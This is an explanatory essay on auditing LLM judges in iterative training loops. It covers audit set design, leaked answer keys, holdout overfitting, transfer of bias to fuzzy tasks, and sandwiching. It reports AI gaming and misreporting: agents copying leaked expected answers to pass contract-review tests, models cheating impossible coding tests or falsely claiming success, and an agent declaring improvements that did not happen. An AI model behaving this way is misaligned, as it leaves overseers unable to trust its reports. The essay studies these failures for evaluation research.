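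Sampling labels is more stable than always choosing the likelier one because it preserves proportions. If people label two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs "nurse" and one-third "doctor", a model that always gives the likelier label will call everyone a nurse, and the next model will learn from those labels. Similarly, a judge that is 60% confident in the first of two answers should report the 60%, as Lee and colleagues' judge did, because reporting only "first" turns a slight preference into a certain one.

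The limit measures distance from the human labels, so it doesn't capture bias that the human labelers share. It also covers only bias that builds up because a model learns from its own or its predecessors' labels. If a separate judge supplies the labels, its bias enters the data in full in the first round.

### A fixed set and a fresh sample

A repeated audit needs two sets of items. The first is a fixed, hidden set of answers with gold labels, which every version of the judge marks. The second is a fresh random sample of the trained model's current answers, which experts label in each round.

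The answers and gold labels in the fixed set stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift the results by more than ordinary variation between runs. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used such a set to determine whether a falling score meant a worse product or a stricter judge. The judge kept re-scoring items from the set while scoring new ones. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off false alarms about the product, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

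But a fixed set of old answers can't show how the judge handles tricks the trained model learns later. In the example, the judge's rejection rate for bad answers fell from 70% to 50% once the model learned to pad. The judge would still reject 70% of the bad answers in a fixed set from before the padding, so only the fresh sample would show the problem. If the rejection rate falls on both sets, the judge itself has probably changed.

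*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated audit in use at Netflix, where LLM judges check short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. During tests, people rate about 300 fresh explanations a week. If the judges' agreement with those ratings falls too far, the system rewrites the judges' instructions, subject to human review. Netflix separately tracks the share of good explanations the judges pass and the share of bad ones they reject. It gives the second share three times the weight because viewers see any bad explanation the judges pass.

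The ratings also go into the benchmark that Netflix uses to tune the judges. The benchmark began with about 900 items, 54% of them failures, a much higher share than in the system's output. Adding 300 ordinary items a week soon lowers that share, so the judges' overall agreement on the benchmark could change even if the judges stay the same. To track agreement over time, an auditor would need to report results on the original items separately and keep those items out of tuning. Kong and colleagues hold back test items in their tuning experiments.

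### Why the gap between judge and experts misleads

The most obvious number to follow from round to round is the judge's average score minus the experts'. Unfortunately, it changes when the trained model improves, even if the judge stays exactly the same. For the same example judge, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the gap between the raw score and the true accuracy is

$$p - \theta = (1-\theta)(1-q_0) - \theta(1-q_1) = 0.3 - 0.4\,\theta$$

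| True accuracy | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

The judge made the same kinds of mistake at the same rates throughout. As the trained model improved, there were fewer bad answers for the judge to accept wrongly and more good ones to reject wrongly. A developer who followed the gap would wrongly think that a lenient judge had become accurate and then harsh.

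The gap can also stay constant while the judge gets much worse. Suppose true accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.75 while the share of bad answers that the judge accepts rises from 30% to 70%. The judge's score is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the gap is still +0.10. The auditor should therefore track $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately and, if they suspect a length bias, measure each for long and short answers.

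On a fixed set, $\theta$ can't change, so the gap reflects the judge. But the judge can change without the gap changing. If half of the items are good and both $q_1$ and $q_0$ fall by 10 points, the extra wrong rejections cancel the extra wrong acceptances, so the gap stays the same even though Youden's J falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Tracking the error rates takes more expert labels as the trained model improves, because its bad answers become rare. To find 100 bad answers by random sampling, experts have to label about 200 answers when accuracy is 50% and about 1,000 when it is 90%. With only 300 labels at 90% accuracy, the estimate of $q_0$ would be based on about 30 bad answers, and its margin of error would be plus or minus 16 points if the true rate were 70%.

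### Looking too often

Auditing every round also creates more chances for a false alarm. Li tested rerunning an ordinary significance test at the 5% level whenever a new item comes in, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

Bonferroni's correction is enough for a handful of planned audits. For continuous monitoring, Li uses a betting method. The auditor starts with one imaginary coin. Each time the judge re-marks an item from the fixed set, the auditor bets that the judge's marks have moved away from their earlier average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, however often anyone checks. Testing several criteria at once requires a proportionally higher target.

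### Leaks and worn-out items

A fixed set loses its value if the correct answers reach the models under test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from a system that reviewed commercial contracts. The AI agents found files from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. Without those files, the same system passed 68.1%.

A mistake in the answer key exposed the leak. To pass one case, the agents had to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract. No honest reading would support that answer, but the agents gave it. Wahi now plants such impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An auditor could add a few to a fixed set, as long as they don't count toward the judge's error rates.

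Scores on reused items can also become less reliable without any leak, because people make decisions based on the results. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge's instructions on the same 100 items and keeps the best. If all 20 are really 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 87% on average. The extra 7 points come from luck and will disappear on new items.

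Something similar may have happened to Wahi's judge of code quality. After being tuned on 15 code directories, it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since engineers had scored only 15 of the directories and a model had scored the rest. In another test, a judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, so an optimiser added them to every explanation. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding defects.

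Statisticians call this overfitting to the holdout set, and a larger set of the usual kind doesn't fully solve it. The standard formulas assume that nobody chose the model by looking at the test items, which stops being true once results from one round shape the next. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the cost of the safest remedy, a new test set in every round. To measure all of $T$ successive models to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ that any estimate is further off, the total number of items has to be

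$$n \ge \frac{T\ln(2T/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten rounds, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,200 items per round, or 12,000 in all. The formula is conservative, but even a third of that number would be a lot of expert labels. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm that needs fewer labels because it checks many successive models against the same hidden set while provably avoiding overfitting. It draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any published result reveals about a single item.

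A simpler precaution is to tell developers as little as possible about the hidden cases. Wahi's optimiser sees the failures on its training cases, but the system records only the overall pass rate for the hidden ones. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could shift the result by one case.

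The auditor can also replace part of the fixed set each round, say a fifth, and have the same judge mark both the old items and their replacements. If the judge does clearly better on the old items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked or become unreliable through repeated use. The auditor should immediately remove from the fixed set any item that developers use for tuning.

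Wrong gold labels do more damage in a loop than in a single audit. One of Wahi's labels marked a contract as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser counted the system's correct objection as an error and deleted the tax rules from its instructions. If a judge disagrees with the same gold label round after round, an expert should check the label before anyone corrects the judge.

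### Agents that mistake stagnation for progress

Long-running AI agents can revise their work and judge the result over many rounds without human involvement. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more users. After each change, a simulation of visitors that the agent couldn't access counted the sign-ups. This loop didn't train a model, but it shows how much the progress recorded inside a loop can differ from the results outside it.

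In their main experiment, Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, testing each in three runs of six cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups had not risen in 56% of them.

| Who decided | Share of accepted changes that brought no gain | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI judge | 44% | 86.7 |
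| The visitor count | 0% | 113.0 |

The zero is true by definition, because selecting by visitor count kept only changes that raised sign-ups. Even the agent's own decisions led to a net gain over the starting level of about 33 sign-ups. In one run, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a testimonial and other standard marketing features and called each one an improvement, but they lowered sign-ups to 91.

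The stronger judge saw the full pages and every change, and had instructions to reject anything doubtful. It still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the useful ones. Its reasons were plausible as marketing advice, but it could not tell from what it read how these visitors would react.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task with five requirements that it could check on the page, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. The judge accepted no useless changes. The agent's own verdicts hardly improved, and 50% of the changes it accepted brought no gain. So an AI judge inside the loop can work well when it can check the evidence of success directly, but the loop needs outside measurements when that evidence isn't available inside it.

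This is a pilot study with one agent model, three runs per condition and simulated visitors. The visitor count was also an imperfect measure of success. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose and the change counted as an improvement, but the AI judge's feedback was critical because the extra accounts would be unverified.

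## Whether results on checkable tasks carry over to questions without agreed answers

Park and Choi's stronger AI judge did well when it could check the requirements on the page and badly when success depended on how visitors would react. An auditor who had tested it only on the checkable task would have called it reliable. Developers use judges on many questions of the harder kind, such as whether a story is gripping or a research plan is promising, and these often have no answer key.

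### The part of the bias that anchors cannot measure

An audit on anchors supports a conclusion about the target domain only through this equation:

$$b_{\text{target}} = b_{\text{anchor}} + d$$

Here $b_{\text{target}}$ is the judge's bias in the target domain, $b_{\text{anchor}}$ is its bias on the anchors, and $d$ is the difference. The audit estimates $b_{\text{anchor}}$. To measure $d$, the auditor would need trusted verdicts in the target domain, and enough of those would make the anchors unnecessary. So the auditor has to make an assumption about $d$, usually that the same cause produces the bias in both places and acts with similar strength.

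In the earlier invented example, the judge had a length bias of 24 points, give or take about 12. If the auditor assumes that $d$ lies between −5 and 5 points, the bias in the target domain is between 7 and 41 points. With a hundred times as many answers, the sampling error falls to about 1 point and the range narrows to 18–30 points. Adding more maths problems would hardly narrow the range further, because most of the remaining width comes from the assumption about $d$.

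The assumption is plausible for length. In the model of paired comparisons used earlier, the judge adds $c\,(x_a - x_b)$ to the difference in quality, where $x$ describes some feature of an answer and $c$ is the judge's bonus for it. Every answer has a length, so the auditor can vary length on maths problems and measure $c$. If the judge responds to length itself, $c$ may well be similar on essays.

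Now let $x$ be how far an answer leans to the political left. Two solutions to an equation both have $x = 0$, so the term is zero whatever the value of $c$, and a neutral judge and a partisan one would give the same verdicts on maths problems. Checkable questions with a political edge, such as whether a crime rate rose under a particular government, could trigger some of the lean, but the facts might limit it in a way they wouldn't on a question about values.

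Even a length bias can look very different in two domains. The bonus that raises a judge's acceptance rate from 20% to 44% would raise it from 2% to 6% if the judge otherwise rated the answer as almost certainly wrong, and from 50% to 76% if it rated right and wrong as equally likely. A judge that is good at maths will therefore look almost unbiased on maths problems. The auditor should carry over the bonus $c$, measured in log-odds, rather than the change in percentage points.

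The bonus may also change, for example if a judge relies on length when it can't check the content. General leniency doesn't always carry over. In Buckley and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient than physicians on emergency cases and harsher on diagnostic puzzles, although both tasks were medical. Fiedler's judges also had a much lower Youden's J in biology than in maths when they marked the same model's answers.

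An auditor can get a rough idea of the size of $d$ by measuring $c$ in several checkable domains and looking at the spread. With $k$ domains, an average bonus $\bar c$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% range for one more domain is

$$\bar c \pm t\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

where $t$ is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, 3.18 for four domains. Suppose the length bonus is 0.9 in maths, 1.0 in code, 1.1 on medical exam questions and 1.3 on legal ones. The range for a fifth domain is then about 0.5 to 1.7, so the judge probably favours long answers there too, but by an uncertain amount. The calculation treats the target domain as one more draw from the same pool. That is a weaker form of the same assumption, and a domain where nobody can check the answers may be unlike all four.

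### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose an auditor starts with a 30% chance that the judge has a certain bias in the target domain. The audit detects 80% of the biases that show on the anchors, and it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing shows. Let $t$ now be the probability that a bias in the target domain shows on the anchors at all. If the bias exists, the chance that the audit comes out clean anyway is

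$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{bias}) = 0.2\,t + 0.95\,(1-t)$$

The second term uses 0.95 because a bias that doesn't show on the anchors gives the same results as no bias. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the judge is biased after a clean audit:

$$P(\text{bias} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.3 \times P(\text{clean} \mid \text{bias})}{0.3 \times P(\text{clean} \mid \text{bias}) + 0.7 \times 0.95}$$

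| How often the bias shows on the anchors | Chance of a clean audit despite the bias | Chance of bias after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 8% |
| Half the time | 58% | 21% |
| One time in five | 80% | 27% |
| Never | 95% | 30% |

If the bias always shows on the anchors, a clean result lowers the chance of bias from 30% to about 8%. If it shows only one time in five, the chance falls to about 27%. A bigger audit would help little in the second case, because even one that detected every bias that shows on the anchors would lower the chance only to about 26%.

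An alarm is more informative than no alarm. If a bias in the target domain again has a one-in-five chance of showing on the anchors, an alarm raises the probability of bias from 30% to 63%. This assumes that no judge has the bias only on the anchors. If one in ten of the judges without the bias in the target domain had it on the anchors, an alarm would raise the probability only to 41%.

The value of $t$ is close to 1 for some biases and close to 0 for others, so passing the audit means different things for different biases. If a judge doesn't favour padded maths answers over unpadded ones, that is decent evidence that it has no length bias on questions without agreed answers, but it is no evidence about political bias.

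### A reliability signal on five unseen tasks

Researchers can measure transfer directly when both domains have trusted labels. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, did this for a signal of when a judge is likely to be wrong, which they read from the judge's activations, the lists of numbers that an LLM computes internally as it processes a text. They built the signal in four steps:

1. Collect verdicts known to be right or wrong, and group them by verdict (first answer better, second answer better, tie).
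2. Within each group, average the activations just before the judge gives its verdict, once over the right verdicts and once over the wrong ones.
3. Subtract the "wrong" average from the "right" average to get a direction for that verdict.
4. Score a new verdict by how closely its activations point in that direction (the cosine of the angle between them).

Without the grouping, if a judge is usually wrong when it declares a tie, a single direction for all verdicts might only separate ties from other verdicts.

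Xu, Razak and colleagues computed the directions for a judge based on Qwen3-8B from the JudgeLM training set, then applied them unchanged to five other judging tasks. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the table also includes results for directions computed from each task's own labels and for the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict.

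| Judging task | Directions from JudgeLM | Judge's own probability | Directions from the task's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (best of four answers) | 0.760 | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Auto-J (human preferences) | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.721 |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| LLMBar (misleading answers) | 0.565 | 0.576 | 0.745 |
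| Average | 0.677 | 0.689 | 0.729 |

Every figure in the first column is above 0.5, so some of the signal carried over. But most of it was lost, since the AUROC for the three verdicts was between 0.917 and 0.950 on JudgeLM pairs set aside for validation. The judge's own probability, which takes no extra work, did at least as well on all five tasks.

LLMBar, whose answers are designed to mislead judges, is the most instructive case. Directions transferred from JudgeLM did barely better than guessing, while directions from LLMBar's own labels reached 0.745. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer on the same data, but the activations evidently contained useful information that the JudgeLM directions missed.

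Applying the range formula to the five figures in the first column gives 0.43 to 0.93 for a sixth task, from worse than guessing to excellent. Computing an AUROC requires reference labels, so all five tasks have them, and a question without an agreed answer may be further from JudgeLM than any of the five. The signal also measures only how likely a verdict is to be wrong, not whether the errors lean in one direction.

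In the same study, Xu, Razak and colleagues also trained the judge further on five batches of human votes from Chatbot Arena, using the signal to decide which examples to emphasise. Its average score rose on all four of the pairwise test sets, including from 56% to 65% on LLMBar. But its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 fell from 81% to 50%. The judge had been relatively good at questions where the best answer declined the request, and further training reversed this, which looks like a new bias against refusals. A developer who audited the judge only on the four pairwise sets would have seen improvement on all of them and missed the apparent bias.

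Labels from the domain itself remedied the problem. A short training run on 300 labelled RewardBench 2 items raised accuracy on separate safety questions from about 50% to 87% when the researchers chose the items with their signal, and to 81% when they chose them at random. The training lowered accuracy on MT-Bench by about one point.

### How much of a preference can anyone check?

An audit on checkable tasks would cover most of what matters if people's preferences in the target domain depended mostly on things a program can verify. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such an audit would miss. Their dataset covers seven fields and 42 prediction tasks, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people had already made for their own reasons, such as votes on stories, decisions to merge code and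 prizes for papers.

For each task they compared three ways of predicting which texts people had rewarded:

- Verifiable: a model that sees only the results of programs, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- Articulable: a model that also sees an LLM's scores on criteria someone can put into words, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps".
- Full: a model (Llama 3.1 8B) trained on the texts and people's choices themselves, along with those scores.

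Whatever the full model predicts beyond the articulable one is preference that people share but that the criteria don't capture. The articulable share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For votes on short stories posted to Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%.

Over the 42 tasks, programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of the shared preference. Adding written criteria raised the share to at least 85% in coding, maths, journalism and law, but only to 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These are figures for whole fields, and on some individual maths and coding tasks, programs and criteria together missed more than a quarter of the shared preference. Programs did badly on humour, but surprisingly, written criteria such as "misdirection" accounted for about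 85% of the predictable part of Reddit's votes on jokes.

The maths result matters most for auditors. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUROC of at most 0.55. Written criteria about rigour and clarity reached 0.65 to 0.66. This may be partly because most answers on such a site are correct, so correctness can't distinguish them, and because the checking programs were imperfect. But a judge choosing among mostly correct answers will also seldom need to tell right from wrong, which is the skill that an audit based on right and wrong answers tests.

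The part missing from the articulable model affects which text wins. When the full model and the articulable model chose different papers as the most cited of a group, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. When they disagreed about which maths answer had been accepted, it was right 1.4 times as often. On 7,236 stories written by LLMs, the articulable model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice. A judge that followed the written criteria would therefore lean toward eventful stories full of dialogue, and no maths problem could reveal that preference. However, nobody asked people about these stories, so the result shows only that the two models disagree.

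Spangher and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate the gap. They searched for more criteria, and on the Reddit stories, increasing the number from 8 to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. Stronger LLM scorers added at most 0.031 on any task. They also looked for shortcuts that would inflate the full model's performance, such as the time of posting, and corrected for them. On the Reddit stories, this reduced the full model's advantage but didn't remove it.

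No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so an experienced editor might still put into words what the automatic search missed. The researchers say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't state. The labels are also imperfect measures of quality, since citations partly reflect attention and votes partly reflect fashion. If the full model has learned what is fashionable, a judge that ignores fashion isn't wrong just because it disagrees with the crowd.

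### The case for relying on generalisation

Developers already rely on transfer when they train models mainly on tasks with checkable answers and then use them, as judges or otherwise, on tasks without. The strongest claim for transfer is that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks without checkable answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), attributes this view to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Its supporters can point out that models already write well, although no program can verify good writing.

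Much of the argument concerns alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because developers hope that AI agents will soon do a large part of it. In replies to readers of his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike defends a more modest version of the case. He argues that an AI researcher at the human level doesn't have to generalise far beyond human ability, so developers can collect examples of the work from human researchers, and that most of the small judgement calls in a project don't matter much. He also expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which lets them notice and correct for mistakes that the models share. Leike concedes that getting models to do better on tasks without clear criteria is one of the weakest points of the plan, and that it isn't clear how to go far beyond the human level.

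Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a lot of alignment research is experimental and resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about evaluating other kinds of alignment research.

### The case that human judgement is itself flawed

Bowkis and colleagues object that all of this requires someone who can recognise a good answer. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people get right even if they can't define a bus. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, however, human judgement is systematically wrong.

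Their main example is the plan to have AI agents test whether their successors are safe. The final product is an overall estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't measure this directly, because letting a dangerous agent loose to see what it does would be unacceptable. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results prove. If people are consistently too easily convinced, agents trained on their approval will produce research that is convincing but wrong, without intending to deceive.

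Training can also increase the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90, and training removes nine-tenths of those 90. The agent now makes only 19 errors, but reviewers still miss 10 of them, so their catch rate has fallen from 90% to 47%. An audit that relies on the same reviewers becomes less trustworthy as the trained model gets better.

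Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be harder to check than human research for other reasons too. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. They may also produce too much for people to review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. And because the agents share training data and sometimes weights, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

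Shared mistakes can make combined evidence look stronger than it is. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. The same problem applies to clean audits. In the earlier case, a bias shows on checkable tasks one time in five. Treating ten clean audits as independent evidence would lower the estimated chance of bias from 30% to 7%. But all ten audits will miss a bias that doesn't show on checkable tasks, so the correct estimate is still about 26%.

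Part of the case for generalisation is that models write well. Bowkis and colleagues say they do so because people can tell good writing from bad and trained the models on that judgement, so the example is no evidence about tasks where people can't tell good answers from bad. Spangher and colleagues' results fit this reading. Readers can judge stories even though what they like is hard to put into words, and an ordinary model learned a good deal of it from their choices.

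They reply that in the history of science, individual judgement was often poor and repeated testing corrected it. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Repeated testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test, and it could fail in AI safety if a developer learns that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

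Supporters of generalisation can fairly reply that human researchers also do alignment research with flawed judgement, so AI should be compared with them and not with perfection. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to catch, but they don't measure this, and evaluators did catch the failures they cite from current systems. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. As long as errors are this visible, Leike's feedback loop can work.

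An auditor's choice between the two sides depends on the question the judge has to answer. If people judge well but can't explain how, as with stories, Leike's remedy is the right one. The auditor can collect human verdicts in the target domain and measure the bias there without assuming anything about $d$. If people are also biased, their verdicts will share that bias, and the audit will measure only the difference between the judge's bias and theirs. Checkable tasks avoid this problem but may not trigger the bias at all.

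General progress on fuzzy tasks wouldn't answer this question either, because a judge can improve on average while one bias grows, as happened with the safety questions in RewardBench 2. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict it or find better ways to evaluate the hard tasks themselves. Most of the experiments they propose for either approach need substitute tasks that are hard to judge but have a known answer.

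## Building reference cases where no agreed answer exists

A bias found on test cases is more likely to carry over to questions without agreed answers if the test cases resemble those questions. To make the test cases more similar, auditors can use questions that only experts can answer, wait for events to settle a question, or change one thing in a text to see whether the AI's verdict changes. They can also train a known bias into a model and check whether an audit detects it.

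### Questions that only experts can settle

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. It uses a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who grade the results at the end. Until then, the non-experts can't check what the model tells them, just as a developer can't when a question has no agreed answer.

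To audit AI feedback this way, a developer with no medical training could choose between medical answers using an AI judge and whatever checks seem sensible. Physicians would then grade the choices. Like an ordinary expert audit, this would show which biases the judge has, but it would also show which of them the developer failed to catch.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind. Ten people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chat model and another 100 without it. Five answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question.

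| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either alone, but they could have done so without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. They score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%, like the people working alone. If they instead copy the model on the rest, and it is right 57% of the time, as it was when asked directly, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what people scored with the model.

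The match could be a coincidence, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found some support for this explanation when they reanalysed the data. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. If people mostly relied on what they already knew, their advantage will shrink as models gain knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions that few could answer unaided, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. The model's answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by always copying its answer.

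On the question the model got wrong, only 72 of the 192 people reached the right answer, and in 20 of those cases the model had supported the right answer during the conversation after all. Half the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. This helped when the model was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. A developer who checks a judge's verdicts by discussing them with the judge could adopt its bias in the same way.

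Both experiments used answer keys in place of experts. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the right answer after each question, which let people learn when to trust the model. They left out the best performer in each group of five because that person beat the model without help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is closer to the original design. In it, a user who lacks the software expertise to check the result guides a model as it writes a document, and an expert who took no part grades how well the document matches what the user wanted.

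Sandwiching assumes that the experts are right, and that an oversight method that works when experts can check the answers also works when nobody can. Little practical experience supports the second assumption. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

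### Questions that events settle later

Some questions have no known answer today but will have one in a few months. An auditor can have the judge compare two forecasts and their supporting arguments, then store the verdict until the outcome is known. Neither the judge nor the auditor has access to the outcome beforehand, so the judge has to assess the reasoning, as it does on an open question.

Past events are quicker to use than future ones, but telling a model to ignore what it knows about them works only partly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that such instructions close only 48% of the gap to real ignorance. Models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining gaps, although their written reasoning looked the cleanest. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) likewise warns that a model may be using a remembered outcome even if that outcome never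 appears in its reasoning.

Events that happened after the model's training cutoff are a safer choice. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) used a geopolitical crisis that began after the cutoff of every model it tested, and gave the models only the information available at each point in the crisis. *WorldReasoner* (2026) also drops questions that were already open at the cutoff, because the official date is only a rough guide to what a model has learned.

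Models that can search the web may still find the answer there. *OracleProto* (2026) filtered out pages with later information, then checked 10,000 of the remaining search results. An LLM flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as revealing something that happened after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a check of 1,000 unflagged results. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged results could still be leaks, which would bring the total to about 1.7%. Even at 1.37%, a model that reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about 24% of questions, assuming leaks are independent.

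Luck also affects the outcomes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% is better than one of 40%. But 30% of the time the event doesn't happen and the worse forecast looks better, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong in those cases.

Fortunately, luck does much less harm to the measurement of a bias. Suppose each pair has one forecast with a long explanation and one with a short explanation, and each kind is better half the time. The judge wrongly picks the long one in 30% of the pairs where the short one is better, and wrongly picks the short one in 10% of the pairs where the long one is better. If the outcome points to the worse forecast 30% of the time, the measured error rates are

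$$0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 48\%, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 28\%$$

The average error rate nearly doubles, from 20% to 38%, but the difference between the two rates is still 20 points. So the auditor can't learn how accurate the judge is, but can still measure its length bias, as long as luck is unrelated to the length of the explanation. Because of the extra noise, the audit needs about one and a half times as many pairs for the same precision.

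This design assumes that the judge treats questions with a definite outcome the same way as questions without one. That is plausible if the questions are forecasts about next year's elections and forecasts about the next decade. It is less plausible if the question is whether a research plan is promising, which people may still dispute after the work is done. Outcomes also can't show whether a forecaster reasoned well, since a bad argument can lead to a correct forecast.

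### Pairs of texts that differ in one respect

People who disagree about how good an essay is may still agree that deleting its main argument makes it worse and that changing the font doesn't. An auditor can use this to make pairs of texts that differ in one respect. The judge's verdict should change if the difference matters and stay the same if it doesn't. Most tests of judge bias make only irrelevant changes, such as padding an answer or reversing the order of two answers.

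Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a study from August 2026, tested both. They measured

$$S = P(\text{verdict stays} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. A good S is therefore no evidence that the judge's verdicts depend on what it is supposed to judge.

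The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one basin. An edit can extend the claim to all basins, or strengthen its wording so that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, formality or word order.

LLMs wrote and pre-screened the edits, and people decided which ones mattered. Three annotators compared the original and edited versions of 478 texts without knowing which was which. Chen, Chen and colleagues kept the pairs for which a majority confirmed the intended effect, and excluded any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. That left 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones. Seven small or low-cost judges then graded the texts, and the researchers set a cutoff for each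 judge so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

| Judge | Stays after irrelevant edit | Changes after wider scope | Changes after stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

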